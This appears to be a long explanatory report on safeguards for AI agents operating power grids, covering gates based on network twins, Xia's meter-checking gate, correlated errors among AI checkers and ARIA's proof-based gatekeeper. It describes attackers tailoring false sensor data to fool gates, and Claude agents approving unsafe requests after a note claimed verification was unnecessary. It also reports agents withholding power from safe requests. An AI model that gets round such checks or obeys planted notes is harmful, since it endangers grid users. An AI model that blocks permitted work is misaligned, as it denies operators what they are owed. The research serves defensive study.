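DC power flow calculates where the power goes once the grid has settled after a command. It leaves out the seconds before that, when generators can fall out of step with one another, and assumes that every voltage stays at its normal level. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that took a line out of service on a simulated grid and found that the voltage at two buses had risen too high. The agent lowered the settings of some generators and reran the calculation, which showed no remaining violations. TwinGridShield would not have detected the high voltages. Rafy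 lists voltage limits and dynamic behaviour among the things his test left out. A more detailed twin could include both, but its checks would be slower.

A command can also leave the grid within its limits but one fault away from a blackout. Suppose all the lines in the three-bus grid really can carry 100 MW. Before the agent acts, the town would keep its power if any one line failed, because the remaining route can carry the full 90 MW. After the agent opens the direct line, a fault on either of the other two would cut the town off. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single piece of equipment, a rule known as N-1, but TwinGridShield checks only the state immediately after the command. In aircraft engineers' terms, it checks the constraint set but not the safe set.

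The gate could apply the N-1 rule by simulating each possible fault after each command. For a grid with 5,000 lines, each command would then need about 5,000 checks instead of one, although fast screening methods can reduce the number.

Checking each command on its own can miss a harmful sequence. An attacker who knows the limits could use several permitted commands to remove the grid's spare capacity, then wait for a fault or for demand to rise. These checks also rule out some useful plans, such as one whose first step briefly overloads a line that the second step relieves. Rafy did not test sequences of commands.

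### When many companies use AI at once

Two commands that are safe alone can be dangerous together. In the three-bus grid, opening line 1–3 is safe because power can still flow through bus 2, and opening line 1–2 is safe because power can still flow along line 1–3. If two agents send these commands at the same time, and two gates check them against the same snapshot of the grid, both commands are approved and the power station is disconnected. A single gate could prevent this by handling one command at a time and updating its model after each. That is harder when the agents belong to different companies, each with its own gate and model of the network.

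Researchers at the think tank RAND simulated a slower problem of this kind in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025). They modelled companies that generate electricity and companies that buy it for groups of customers. At each step, one company could change how much it produced or consumed. The score for the whole grid was the total benefit of consumption, minus the cost of generation and a large penalty for any mismatch between generation and consumption.

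The companies chose at random but favoured options with a higher payoff:

probability of choosing option a ∝ e^(T·u(a))

Here *u*(a) is the company's payoff and *T* sets how strongly the company prefers better options. Companies with AI could choose any option, while those without it could choose only options close to what they were already doing. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of AI use.

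Tapia and colleagues write that the grid performed well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold". When few companies had AI, the grid's score rose slowly and remained high. As more companies had it, the score rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it later fell to a much worse level. Companies with AI had the full range of options and occasionally made a very large, bad change that the others could not always compensate for. Companies without AI also made bad choices, but these were small enough for the next company to correct.

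This is weak evidence about real grids. The "AI" that caused the decline was only a wider set of options, with no language model or other learned system. Tapia and colleagues also modelled AI as faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger preference for the best option, but none of these caused the same decline. They could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they had adapted, and their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. The model also does not include overloaded lines or spreading blackouts. RAND's article for general readers leaves out these limits and describes the study as simulations of "a working power grid".

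The mechanism is still plausible, and it suggests a use for a gate. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI companies to options near their current one, the score stabilized, though at a lower level than in the best runs. A gate could impose a similar restriction by capping how far one command may change a generator's output. The cap would need exceptions, because when a large power station fails, other generators may need to increase their output by a large amount within minutes.

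## Power grids: when the safeguard relies on the same data as the agent

A gate such as TwinGridShield usually works from the same data as the agent it checks, so one wrong reading or grid record can lead the agent to propose an unsafe command and the gate to approve it. A more accurate power-flow calculation would not prevent this common-cause failure.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas measures how often this happens on a simulated local grid and proposes a gate that gets some of its data from other sources. The gate is conventional software, not AI. The agents in Xia's trials are built on language models, but the gate would treat a command from any other program the same way.

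### How operators estimate what they do not measure

Measuring a whole grid is expensive. In *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids*, Netto, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) give the example of a transmission grid with 900 buses. To observe it using only precise, synchronised instruments, the operator would need at least 300, which would cost $12 million to $54 million in total.

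Local grids, which carry power from substations to homes and businesses, have few measuring instruments. Operators fill the gaps with demand forecasts, as *Closing the Loop* (2019) explains. *Enhancement of Distribution System State Estimation Using Pruned Physics-Aware Neural Networks* (2021) gives an error of up to 50% for such forecasts, compared with 2% for household smart meters, which normally report power use only every 15 minutes.

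State estimation combines all this information into one picture of the grid. A program searches for the voltages that fit the measurements best, and it gives accurate measurements more weight. The usual method, weighted least squares, finds the state *x* that minimises:

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is what the instrument should show if the grid is in state *x*, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. An instrument with a tenth of another's error gets a hundred times the weight.

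Solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, report their output and voltage. They are often the only precise instruments in their area, so the estimate follows them closely. Suppose the true voltage near a solar system is 1.05 times its nominal value. Forecasts and distant instruments also give 1.05, with a typical error of 0.015, while the inverter's typical error is 0.003. The inverter therefore gets 25 times the weight. If it wrongly reports 1.03, the estimate becomes (25 × 1.03 + 1.05) / 26, or about 1.031.

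Operators run a bad-data check that compares the measurements with the estimate and raises an alarm if they differ too much. In the example, the estimate is within 0.001 of the faulty reading. It is 0.019 away from the forecasts, which is not much more than their typical error, so the check raises no alarm. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) points out that the check also assumes errors are random and unstructured, and deliberate errors violate that assumption. In Xia's simulated grid, typically only about 1% of an error in a solar system's reported power showed up as a difference between that reading and the estimate.

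Many of these readings reach the operator through the internet services of inverter manufacturers or through companies called aggregators, which manage many small solar systems together. Xia cites a 2025 report in which the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three large manufacturers.

### Why the agent and the gate agree

The decisions in Xia's study concern solar exports. Power flowing from solar panels into a local grid raises the voltage there, and the usual upper limit is 1.05 times the nominal value. On sunny days, the operator may cap how much each installation can export. An agent asked to lift the cap for a few installations must judge whether the voltage would stay within the limit.

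Suppose the voltage is really 1.043 and lifting the cap would raise it by 0.012 to 1.055, which is too high. But if false readings have lowered the estimate to 1.033, the agent calculates 1.045 and proposes lifting the cap. The gate starts from the same estimate, also calculates 1.045, and approves.

The safeguard's calculation is correct, and a more capable agent would get the same answer from the same data. Their agreement shows only that both calculated correctly, not that the data are accurate.

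### Rechecking the claim with customer meters

Xia's gate first runs the ordinary check on the network twin. If that check approves the request, the gate takes three further steps:

1. It picks the four metered points where the command should raise the voltage most.
2. It reads the customer meters there, which report through a separate channel, and adds the predicted rise to each reading. Every total has to be within the limit.
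3. It carries out a quarter or half of the request and checks whether the voltages change as predicted.

If any step fails, the gate refuses the request and refers it to control-room staff. In symbols, the second step requires at every chosen point *j*:

yⱼ + Δv̂ⱼ ≤ V_max + τ

Here yⱼ is the meter reading, Δv̂ⱼ is the predicted rise, V_max is the voltage limit and τ is a tolerance, which Xia set to zero in the main test. In the example, an accurate meter reads 1.043. Adding the predicted rise of 0.012 gives 1.055, so the gate blocks the action, however low the false estimate is.

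Xia ranks the points by the size of the voltage rise, not by the predicted voltage. The rise depends mainly on the command and the grid records, so false readings have much less influence on it. If the ranking used predicted voltage, false data that lowered the estimate at the most dangerous point could remove that point from the list. When Xia tested that ranking, the share of unsafe requests that passed the meter check under attack rose from about 3% to 15%.

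The trial step deals with errors in the grid records. If a line has more resistance than recorded, the real rise will exceed the predicted one, which a small trial can reveal but a meter reading taken beforehand cannot. Any constant error in the meter cancels out because the gate reads the same meter before and after the trial. The gate tries half of the request if the readings suggest that this would be safe even with a rise 1.5 times as large as predicted. Otherwise it tries a quarter.

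The meter check also gives a bound on the voltage after the command, vⱼ⁺. Let eⱼ be the meter's error, positive if it reads too high, and let ηⱼ be the largest possible error in the predicted rise. The true starting voltage is yⱼ − eⱼ, and the true rise is at most Δv̂ⱼ + ηⱼ. Adding the two and applying the gate's condition gives:

vⱼ⁺ ≤ V_max + τ − eⱼ + ηⱼ

If a meter reads 0.003 too low and the twin underestimates the rise by 0.001, the voltage could reach 1.054 after an approval. False solar data cannot raise it further unless they also distort the predicted rise. The bound applies only where the gate reads a meter, so the voltage elsewhere could go higher. It also holds only if the meter readings do not depend on the corrupted data or records.

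### The test on 123 buses

Xia used a standard simulated grid with 123 buses and added 26 solar power systems. One model represented the real grid and another served as the operator's twin, so the test could reveal wrong approvals caused by errors in the twin. All 1,654 requests would bring the voltage close to the limit. With correct data, the ordinary gate approved only 3% of the unsafe requests and refused only 3% of the safe ones.

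Xia then simulated an attacker who could falsify the solar systems' readings and knew the operator's model, but had no access to the customer meters. The ordinary gate, with its bad-data check on, approved 95% of the unsafe requests. The table compares this gate with other designs. The middle column covers an innocent mistake, where the records assign a solar system to the wrong one of the grid's three phases.

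| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar readings | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase in records | Safe requests refused, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data check | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar systems | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Customer meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
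| Customer meters plus predicted rise | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| The same plus a trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Safety margins worked poorly because they refused so many safe requests, and an attacker who knows the margin can adjust for it. Asking the solar systems for a second reading did not help against an attacker who could falsify that reading too. The complete gate, in the last row, approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests under attack. Only 147 of the simulated attacks involved an unsafe request, so the statistical range is wide, from 1.3% to 7.3%.

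Refusing 22% of safe requests would be a serious drawback in everyday use, but every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit. The meter check refused 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those more than 0.75% away. An operator could therefore reserve the extra checks for requests close to the limit. More accurate meters would also help, but adding meters might not, because each one is another chance for a false refusal. With 16 meters instead of four, unsafe approvals fell to 0.2%, but the gate refused 37% of safe requests.

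Xia compared checking the customer readings directly with feeding them into the state estimator alongside all the other data, at settings intended to give the same rate of false refusals. Under attack, the direct check approved 8% of unsafe requests and the estimator approach approved 32%. The estimator averaged the four untampered readings with the false ones, which typically corrected only about a sixth of the error. Giving all the solar readings much less weight reduced the estimator approach's approvals to 10% of unsafe requests, but the operator would have to know in advance which channel to distrust.

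### Attacks adapted to the new gate

The attacker in the main test had prepared for the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker tailor the false data to the new gate and tested the attack on fresh cases. The first version of the new gate approved 87% of the unsafe requests. The meter readings were still independent, but the twin had calculated the predicted rise from the solar systems' own reports, so the attacker could influence the prediction.

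Xia changed the twin to calculate the rise from the export caps the operator itself had set. This reduced the figure to 20%, compared with 11% on the same cases for attacks meant for the ordinary gate. Most of the approved violations were small. The gate approved 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a per cent. The attacker chose from a fixed set of methods, so a more inventive attacker might succeed more often.

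The wrong-phase cases show that customer meters are independent of the solar companies' data but not of the operator's own records. The operator uses those records both in the twin and to work out which phase a meter is on, so one wrong entry can cause errors in the twin and in how the operator interprets the meter reading. The trial step catches some of these errors, but 12% of unsafe requests still got through.

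These results come from one author's simulation of one grid, using snapshots instead of continuous operation. Every request near the limit came from the same part of the grid. The method needs on-demand readings from customer meters, which take minutes, so it suits planned changes better than emergencies. The percentages could be quite different on another network, but the weakness of the ordinary gate is likely to be general because it follows from how state estimation weighs its data.

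### Claude agents with access to the meters

Xia also tested whether agents would notice the false data by themselves. Three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) handled requests on the simulated grid in November 2026. They could run the estimator and the twin, read customer meters and try part of an action, but nobody told them that a gate existed.

Xia had expected the agents to fail as the ordinary gate did, but they read customer meters in 89% to 100% of episodes without being asked. When the readings disagreed with the estimate, they reduced, refused or escalated the request. None of the 174 unsafe requests under attack led to a violation. However, the agents released only 68% to 76% of the power asked for in safe requests, while a simple script that trusted the estimate released 96% when combined with Xia's gate.

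When requests came with a note saying that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two unsafe ones without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus ignored the note. Writing the checking procedure into the agents' instructions gave mixed results. With a wrong phase in the records, Haiku's violations fell from four to one out of 23 unsafe requests, while Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These numbers are too small to show whether the instructions helped or harmed.

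Xia then applied the gate to the decisions the agents had made without it. It blocked seven of their eight violations and caused no new ones. In the trial where Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool, they nearly always did. Making it compulsory there did not help, because nearly all their violations came from requests the gate had wrongly approved, mostly where the records listed the wrong phase.

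Making the gate compulsory mattered far more for a script that never called it. All 52 of the script's unsafe requests under attack went ahead when use was voluntary, and none did when it was compulsory. An operator that replaces its agent with a new model every few months can't be sure whether the next one will call the gate voluntarily.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. To make software more reliable, a company can have separate teams write several versions of the same program, then use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases, independently of the others, any given two will fail together once in a million cases.

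*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system without discussing the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is wrong when a computer rounds its numbers.

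Knight and Leveson mention a design already in use around Gothenburg, Sweden, where railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. This kind of design handles disagreement well but gives no protection when both programs make the same mistake.

Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. In the original paper, the researchers acknowledged that the programs were short and that most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical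 software needs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Models from several companies produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, and programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests.

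Voting still helped. Groups of three failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single-program average. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models tend to make the same mistakes when they answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

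Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge other models' answers, which is closer to the work of a safeguard. Each judge had to say which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

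n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three judges, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

The correlation also raises the miss rate that matters for a gate, which is the share of the agent's errors it lets through. Suppose an agent and an AI checker are each wrong in 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 8% of the agent's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases (0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92). The checker therefore misses about 60% of the agent's errors (4.8 / 8), although a test of the checker alone would still show an error rate of 8%.

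Adding models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. On one set of questions, the nine models' unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98% of the questions at least one of the 15 gave the correct answer.

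These studies used exam questions, language puzzles and comparisons of written answers. None involved grid commands, so their figures cannot be applied to a control room.

### What different suppliers, models and data each buy

Buying the checker from another supplier seems to do little by itself to reduce shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that, other things being equal, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. For the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models. A second supplier may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as protection against an outage at the first.

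Checking works better when a different model does it than when a model checks itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking worked better across model families than within one, and that self-checking helped least. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, reports that every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it was not told where the answer came from.

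The models may need to differ a lot. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges on one benchmark to 3.8. But the small models were also wrong more often. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

Checking against different data can help even when the same model does the checking. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can find errors in its own work if it looks up a source again or repeats a calculation to check one specific claim. Xia's results are stronger evidence for a grid. The ordinary gate was a conventional program, not a language model, but it still approved 95% of the unsafe requests because it used the same false readings as the agent. With four meter readings from a separate channel,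 that rate fell to about 3%.

An operator with money for one improvement should therefore probably spend it on separate measurements rather than a second AI model. The operator would first have to trace every input to the gate back to its origin, including the records of which phase each meter is on.

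## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: proofs as the safeguard

TwinGridShield and Xia's gate both calculate what a command would do to the grid and compare the result with fixed limits. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, set out to build a more demanding safeguard. Under it, for example, an AI system could run part of a power grid only if it came with a mathematical proof that the risk of harm stayed below an agreed bound.

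ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for this work and called the safeguard a "gatekeeper". In this gatekeeper, AI systems would help describe the world and search for the proof, but a small conventional program would check the proof. ARIA has since made cybersecurity its priority and dropped the main round of funding for applications in infrastructure before it began.

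### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

The idea comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", was the ARIA programme's first director. His co-authors include Clark Barrett, who had helped prove properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

In this approach, a guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable and how likely the unacceptable ones are allowed to be. The verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

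The world model has to cover both events for which past records give reasonable odds, such as errors in a demand forecast, and events whose odds nobody knows, such as a new kind of attack. For the second kind, it should allow for a range of odds. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk is acceptable.

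The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates its specification. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the weakest is an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A million miles of driving without an intervention is evidence only about similar roads and traffic, and people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. The paper draws a comparison with bridge building, in which about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better.

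TwinGridShield also has a proof, but it covers only the state of the grid after a single command and assumes the network twin is exact. A guaranteed safe system would have a proof about everything the AI might do over a period of time, using a model that allows for its own uncertainty. In principle, such a proof could cover harmful sequences of commands and the seconds before the grid settles, both of which TwinGridShield misses.

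### Hard to find and cheap to check

The proof is a certificate. The page on the theory teams in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes certificates as "efficiently checkable arguments" that a controller meets its specification in a given world model. A small example with invented numbers shows how one works.

Let *x* be how far the grid's frequency is above 50 Hz, in tenths of a hertz, and let *y* be the surplus of generation over demand. One unit of surplus raises the frequency by a tenth of a hertz every second. A controller reduces generation when the frequency is too high or there is a surplus:

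dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −2x − y

The specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz, so *x* must stay between −5 and 5. The controller takes over when *x* is between −2 and 2 and *y* is between −4 and 4.

Each simulation of this system tests only one of infinitely many starting points, whereas a certificate covers them all. The certificate is a function V(x, y) that is low at every permitted starting point and high at every unsafe state, and that never rises as time passes. If such a function exists, the grid cannot get from a permitted starting point to an unsafe state.

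An obvious first guess is V = x² + y². It changes at the rate −2xy − 2y², which is +2 when *x* is 2 and *y* is −1. V can therefore rise, and the guess fails, although this does not mean that the controller is unsafe. A second guess is V = 2x² + y²:

dV/dt = 4xy + 2y(−2x − y) = −2y²

This is never positive, so V never rises. At the start, V is at most 2 × 2² + 4² = 24. At the frequency limit, it is at least 2 × 5² = 50, so the frequency never reaches the limit. Because 2x² can never exceed 24, the frequency stays within about 0.35 Hz of 50 Hz.

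Engineers call such a function a barrier certificate. This one is also a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its resting state and never increases as the system runs. The control barrier functions in the aircraft section are closely related, but they are used to correct commands during flight, whereas this certificate proves in advance that the controller needs no correction.

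Anyone can check the second guess in a minute, but it isn't obvious from the equations that it is the right one. Guessing is hopeless for a neural network that controls hundreds of generators. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, proposes training neural networks to act as certificates. When a candidate fails, the checker returns a counterexample, such as the point where *x* is 2 and *y* is −1, and the AI uses it in the next attempt. Nobody needs to trust the AI that found the certificate, because a bad certificate would fail the check. But the checker itself must be correct, and checking a large network over every possible state takes far more work than checking one line of algebra, as the researchers who verified the ACAS Xu networks found.

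A similar method can limit the probability of harm when demand varies at random. If V is never negative and its expected value never rises, then:

probability that V ever reaches M ≤ V(start) / M

With the numbers above, the limit would be 24/50, or 48%, which is too high to be useful. To bring the limit down to one in a million, V would have to be a million times higher at the unsafe states than at the start. A function like that is much harder to find. One of ARIA's theory teams, at the University of Birmingham, works on certificates of this type.

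### What a proof about grid balancing would have to model

ARIA chose domains such as grid balancing partly for the potential savings. It put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, so a saving of 1% would be worth £70 million a year, more than the whole programme's budget. ARIA also thought that existing AI was too unreliable for such work, so a guarantee could determine whether AI was used.

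The two equations above leave out nearly everything about a real grid. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of simulated grids for training and testing AI controllers, which shows some of what a fuller model contains. In one task, a controller runs 54 generators on a grid with 118 buses for a day, in half-hour steps, using British demand data. Each generator can change its output only so fast and, once switched on or off, must stay that way for a minimum time. The lines can carry only so much power, and the controller must keep some generating capacity in reserve.

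The results also show that training alone is a poor safeguard. A controller trained only to minimise cost spent £1.58 million a day, but it overloaded lines in 36% of cases and left too little reserve in 7%. When Pan and colleagues added penalties for both during training, the reserve shortfalls disappeared, but the controller still overloaded lines 6% of the time and cost £3.50 million a day. With line ratings cut to 85% of normal, the overload rate rose to 16%. Preventing the remaining overloads would require a proof or a gate on each action.

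Even this model uses DC power flow, which ignores voltages and how the grid behaves in the seconds after a fault. A proof about a real control room would also have to cover equipment failures, weather forecast errors, communication delays, and how power companies respond to the AI's decisions. Pan and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

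The specification also affects which commands a gatekeeper can approve. TwinGridShield refuses a command that relieves one of two overloaded lines, because the other would still be overloaded. Ammann suggests that a specification could instead limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A gatekeeper using that specification could approve the command, since it leaves the grid better off than inaction would.

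Researchers have already proved some results about grid models. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes a project that verified learned programs for choosing generators' outputs. Its methods made verification more than 100 times faster in some cases. These proofs also relied on DC power flow, so they show that a learned component can be verified mathematically, but not that it is safe on a real grid.

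### The objection that the model may be wrong

The main objection to this approach, which Andrew Dickson made in a 2024 critique, is that proofs are only as reliable as the model of the world they are based on, and such models are hard to build.

The small frequency example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose clouds clear over many solar farms and the surplus grows by an extra 12 units a second. The certificate still passes every check, because the proof is correct for its equations, which do not include solar power. But the frequency exceeds the limit in less than two seconds and settles 0.6 Hz above 50 Hz.

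More data would not necessarily help. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better-calibrated probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model omits. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors in observations or stored data can still lead to unsafe decisions.

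Proponents reply first that the model does not have to be exact if it is cautious. Instead of predicting solar output, the model could allow for any rate of change up to some maximum. If the extra change never exceeds 5 units a second in either direction, the controller in the example keeps a grid that starts in balance within 0.47 Hz of 50 Hz, even under the worst pattern of changes. With a maximum of 6 units a second, the worst pattern pushes the frequency 0.56 Hz off, so no proof is possible and the gatekeeper would refuse the controller. A wider range therefore makes a proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain, and this approach still requires someone to think of including solar power in the model.

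The second answer in Ammann's thesis is to monitor, while the system is running, whether incoming observations fit the model. This would catch the solar surge, though perhaps too late for a fallback to act. Monitoring works less well when the observations are wrong, like the false solar readings in Xia's simulations. The monitor would then need measurements from a separate source.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that tests have the same weakness, since they rely on the assumption that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. A world model's assumptions are at least written down where other people can examine them. Ammann accepts that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for people to audit them.

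The objection probably matters more for some applications than for others. Power flow follows known equations, so a cautious model of line loadings seems achievable if the operator's records are right. Modelling everything pedestrians and drivers might do is much harder, because the model would either miss some behaviour or allow for so much that no car could move.

### What the energy and transport teams did

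ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for ten teams in a first phase of applications and planned £8.4 million for a second. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, the first teams were to ask potential customers what they needed and turn the answers into simplified test problems. ARIA would then use these problems to judge AI systems developed elsewhere in the programme. The first phase therefore prepared for a gatekeeper without testing one. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of teams as nine.

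**SAFER-ADS**, at the University of York, received £460,000 to study how cars could safely use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Engineers have some experience of showing the safety of narrow components, such as a program that classifies objects in an image. The team, led by Simon Burton, wanted to find out how the safety argument changes when one AI model takes on much more of the driving (University of York, *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding*, 2025).

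This step is hard because a classifier usually has one right answer for each image, while a driver often has several acceptable options. Whether an option is safe also depends on what other road users do next. The team planned to simulate real-world scenarios and write a safety case compatible with existing automotive standards. The announcement contains no results, and the plan did not include tests on public roads. The team would presumably have to show that its simulations resemble real traffic closely enough, a problem that safe.trAIn left unsolved for its synthetic railway images. York also hosts ULTIMATE, one of ARIA's theory projects, which develops models of systems with several kinds of uncertainty.

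**SAINTES**, at the University of Exeter, was about energy systems. Two of its team members later worked on PowerZooJax, but that paper credits other funders, not ARIA, so it is not a result of the programme.

**SAGEflex**, a University of Oxford project, looked at how to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Controlling them all from one place would require too much computing and communication. The team studied multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which AI agents each control their own device and learn to work together. Thomas Morstyn, who led the project, called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption".

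University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* dates the project from February 2025 to May 2026. The project aimed to produce a graded set of test problems, software for training and comparing the agents, and an extension connecting this software to ARIA's gatekeeper. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project page of Morstyn's laboratory, lists two main outputs from 2026. GradMAP is a method for training large groups of agents that accounts for network limits and uncertainty. The other output is a way for AI data centres to help steady the grid's frequency by limiting their processors' power use. Both are learned controllers, so a gatekeeper might guard them. The page lists no gatekeeper among the outputs, which is unsurprising because ARIA had by then cancelled the track meant to develop the general gatekeeper workflow.

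### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had reserved £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. It had already paid for a first phase in which up to five teams worked for three and a half months on full proposals. In November 2025, ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the final applications were due.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, gives the reason. The leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon gain many of the necessary skills without a special project. He would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The £18 million went instead to the programme's mathematical tools, which any capable AI model could then use.

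ARIA next dropped the second phase of applications, in which teams would have worked on physical infrastructure. According to an update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption ARIA thought events had disproved. The first-phase projects could finish as planned, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

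Nora Ammann then replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Her thesis of May 2026 adds a political reason for the programme's change of focus. The original programme was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to AI.

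Cybersecurity came first because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems, and because researchers can get results on software faster than on physical equipment. There was also a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which mathematically verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Verification had always been slow and expensive for large programs, and ARIA hopes that AI can make it faster and cheaper.

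None of these reasons is a technical failure of the gatekeeper. ARIA changed its priorities before anyone in the programme was due to run a gatekeeper on a grid or in a vehicle, so the programme has produced no evidence on whether proofs would work there. The new priority avoids much of Dickson's objection, because a program's code already describes most of what the program will do, while engineers have to build a model of a grid from measurements and records.

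### Verified firewalls and the programme today

By December 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page for security software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks what they build. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and expects to fund only a few.

Energy and transport could still become applications later. Ammann's thesis mentions systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, much like the Simplex design for aircraft, with a certificate for the system as a whole. The programme is due to end in late 2027. As of May 2026, Ammann had not decided whether to hold another funding round for applications in 2027.

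The work most relevant to infrastructure in the meantime may be a verified firewall, which Dalrymple described in November 2025 as his leading idea for a demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now use the internet. A firewall filters the traffic on such a connection, and a verified one would come with a proof that it lets through only what its specification allows. The firewall would be conventional software, even if AI helps to write it and its proof.

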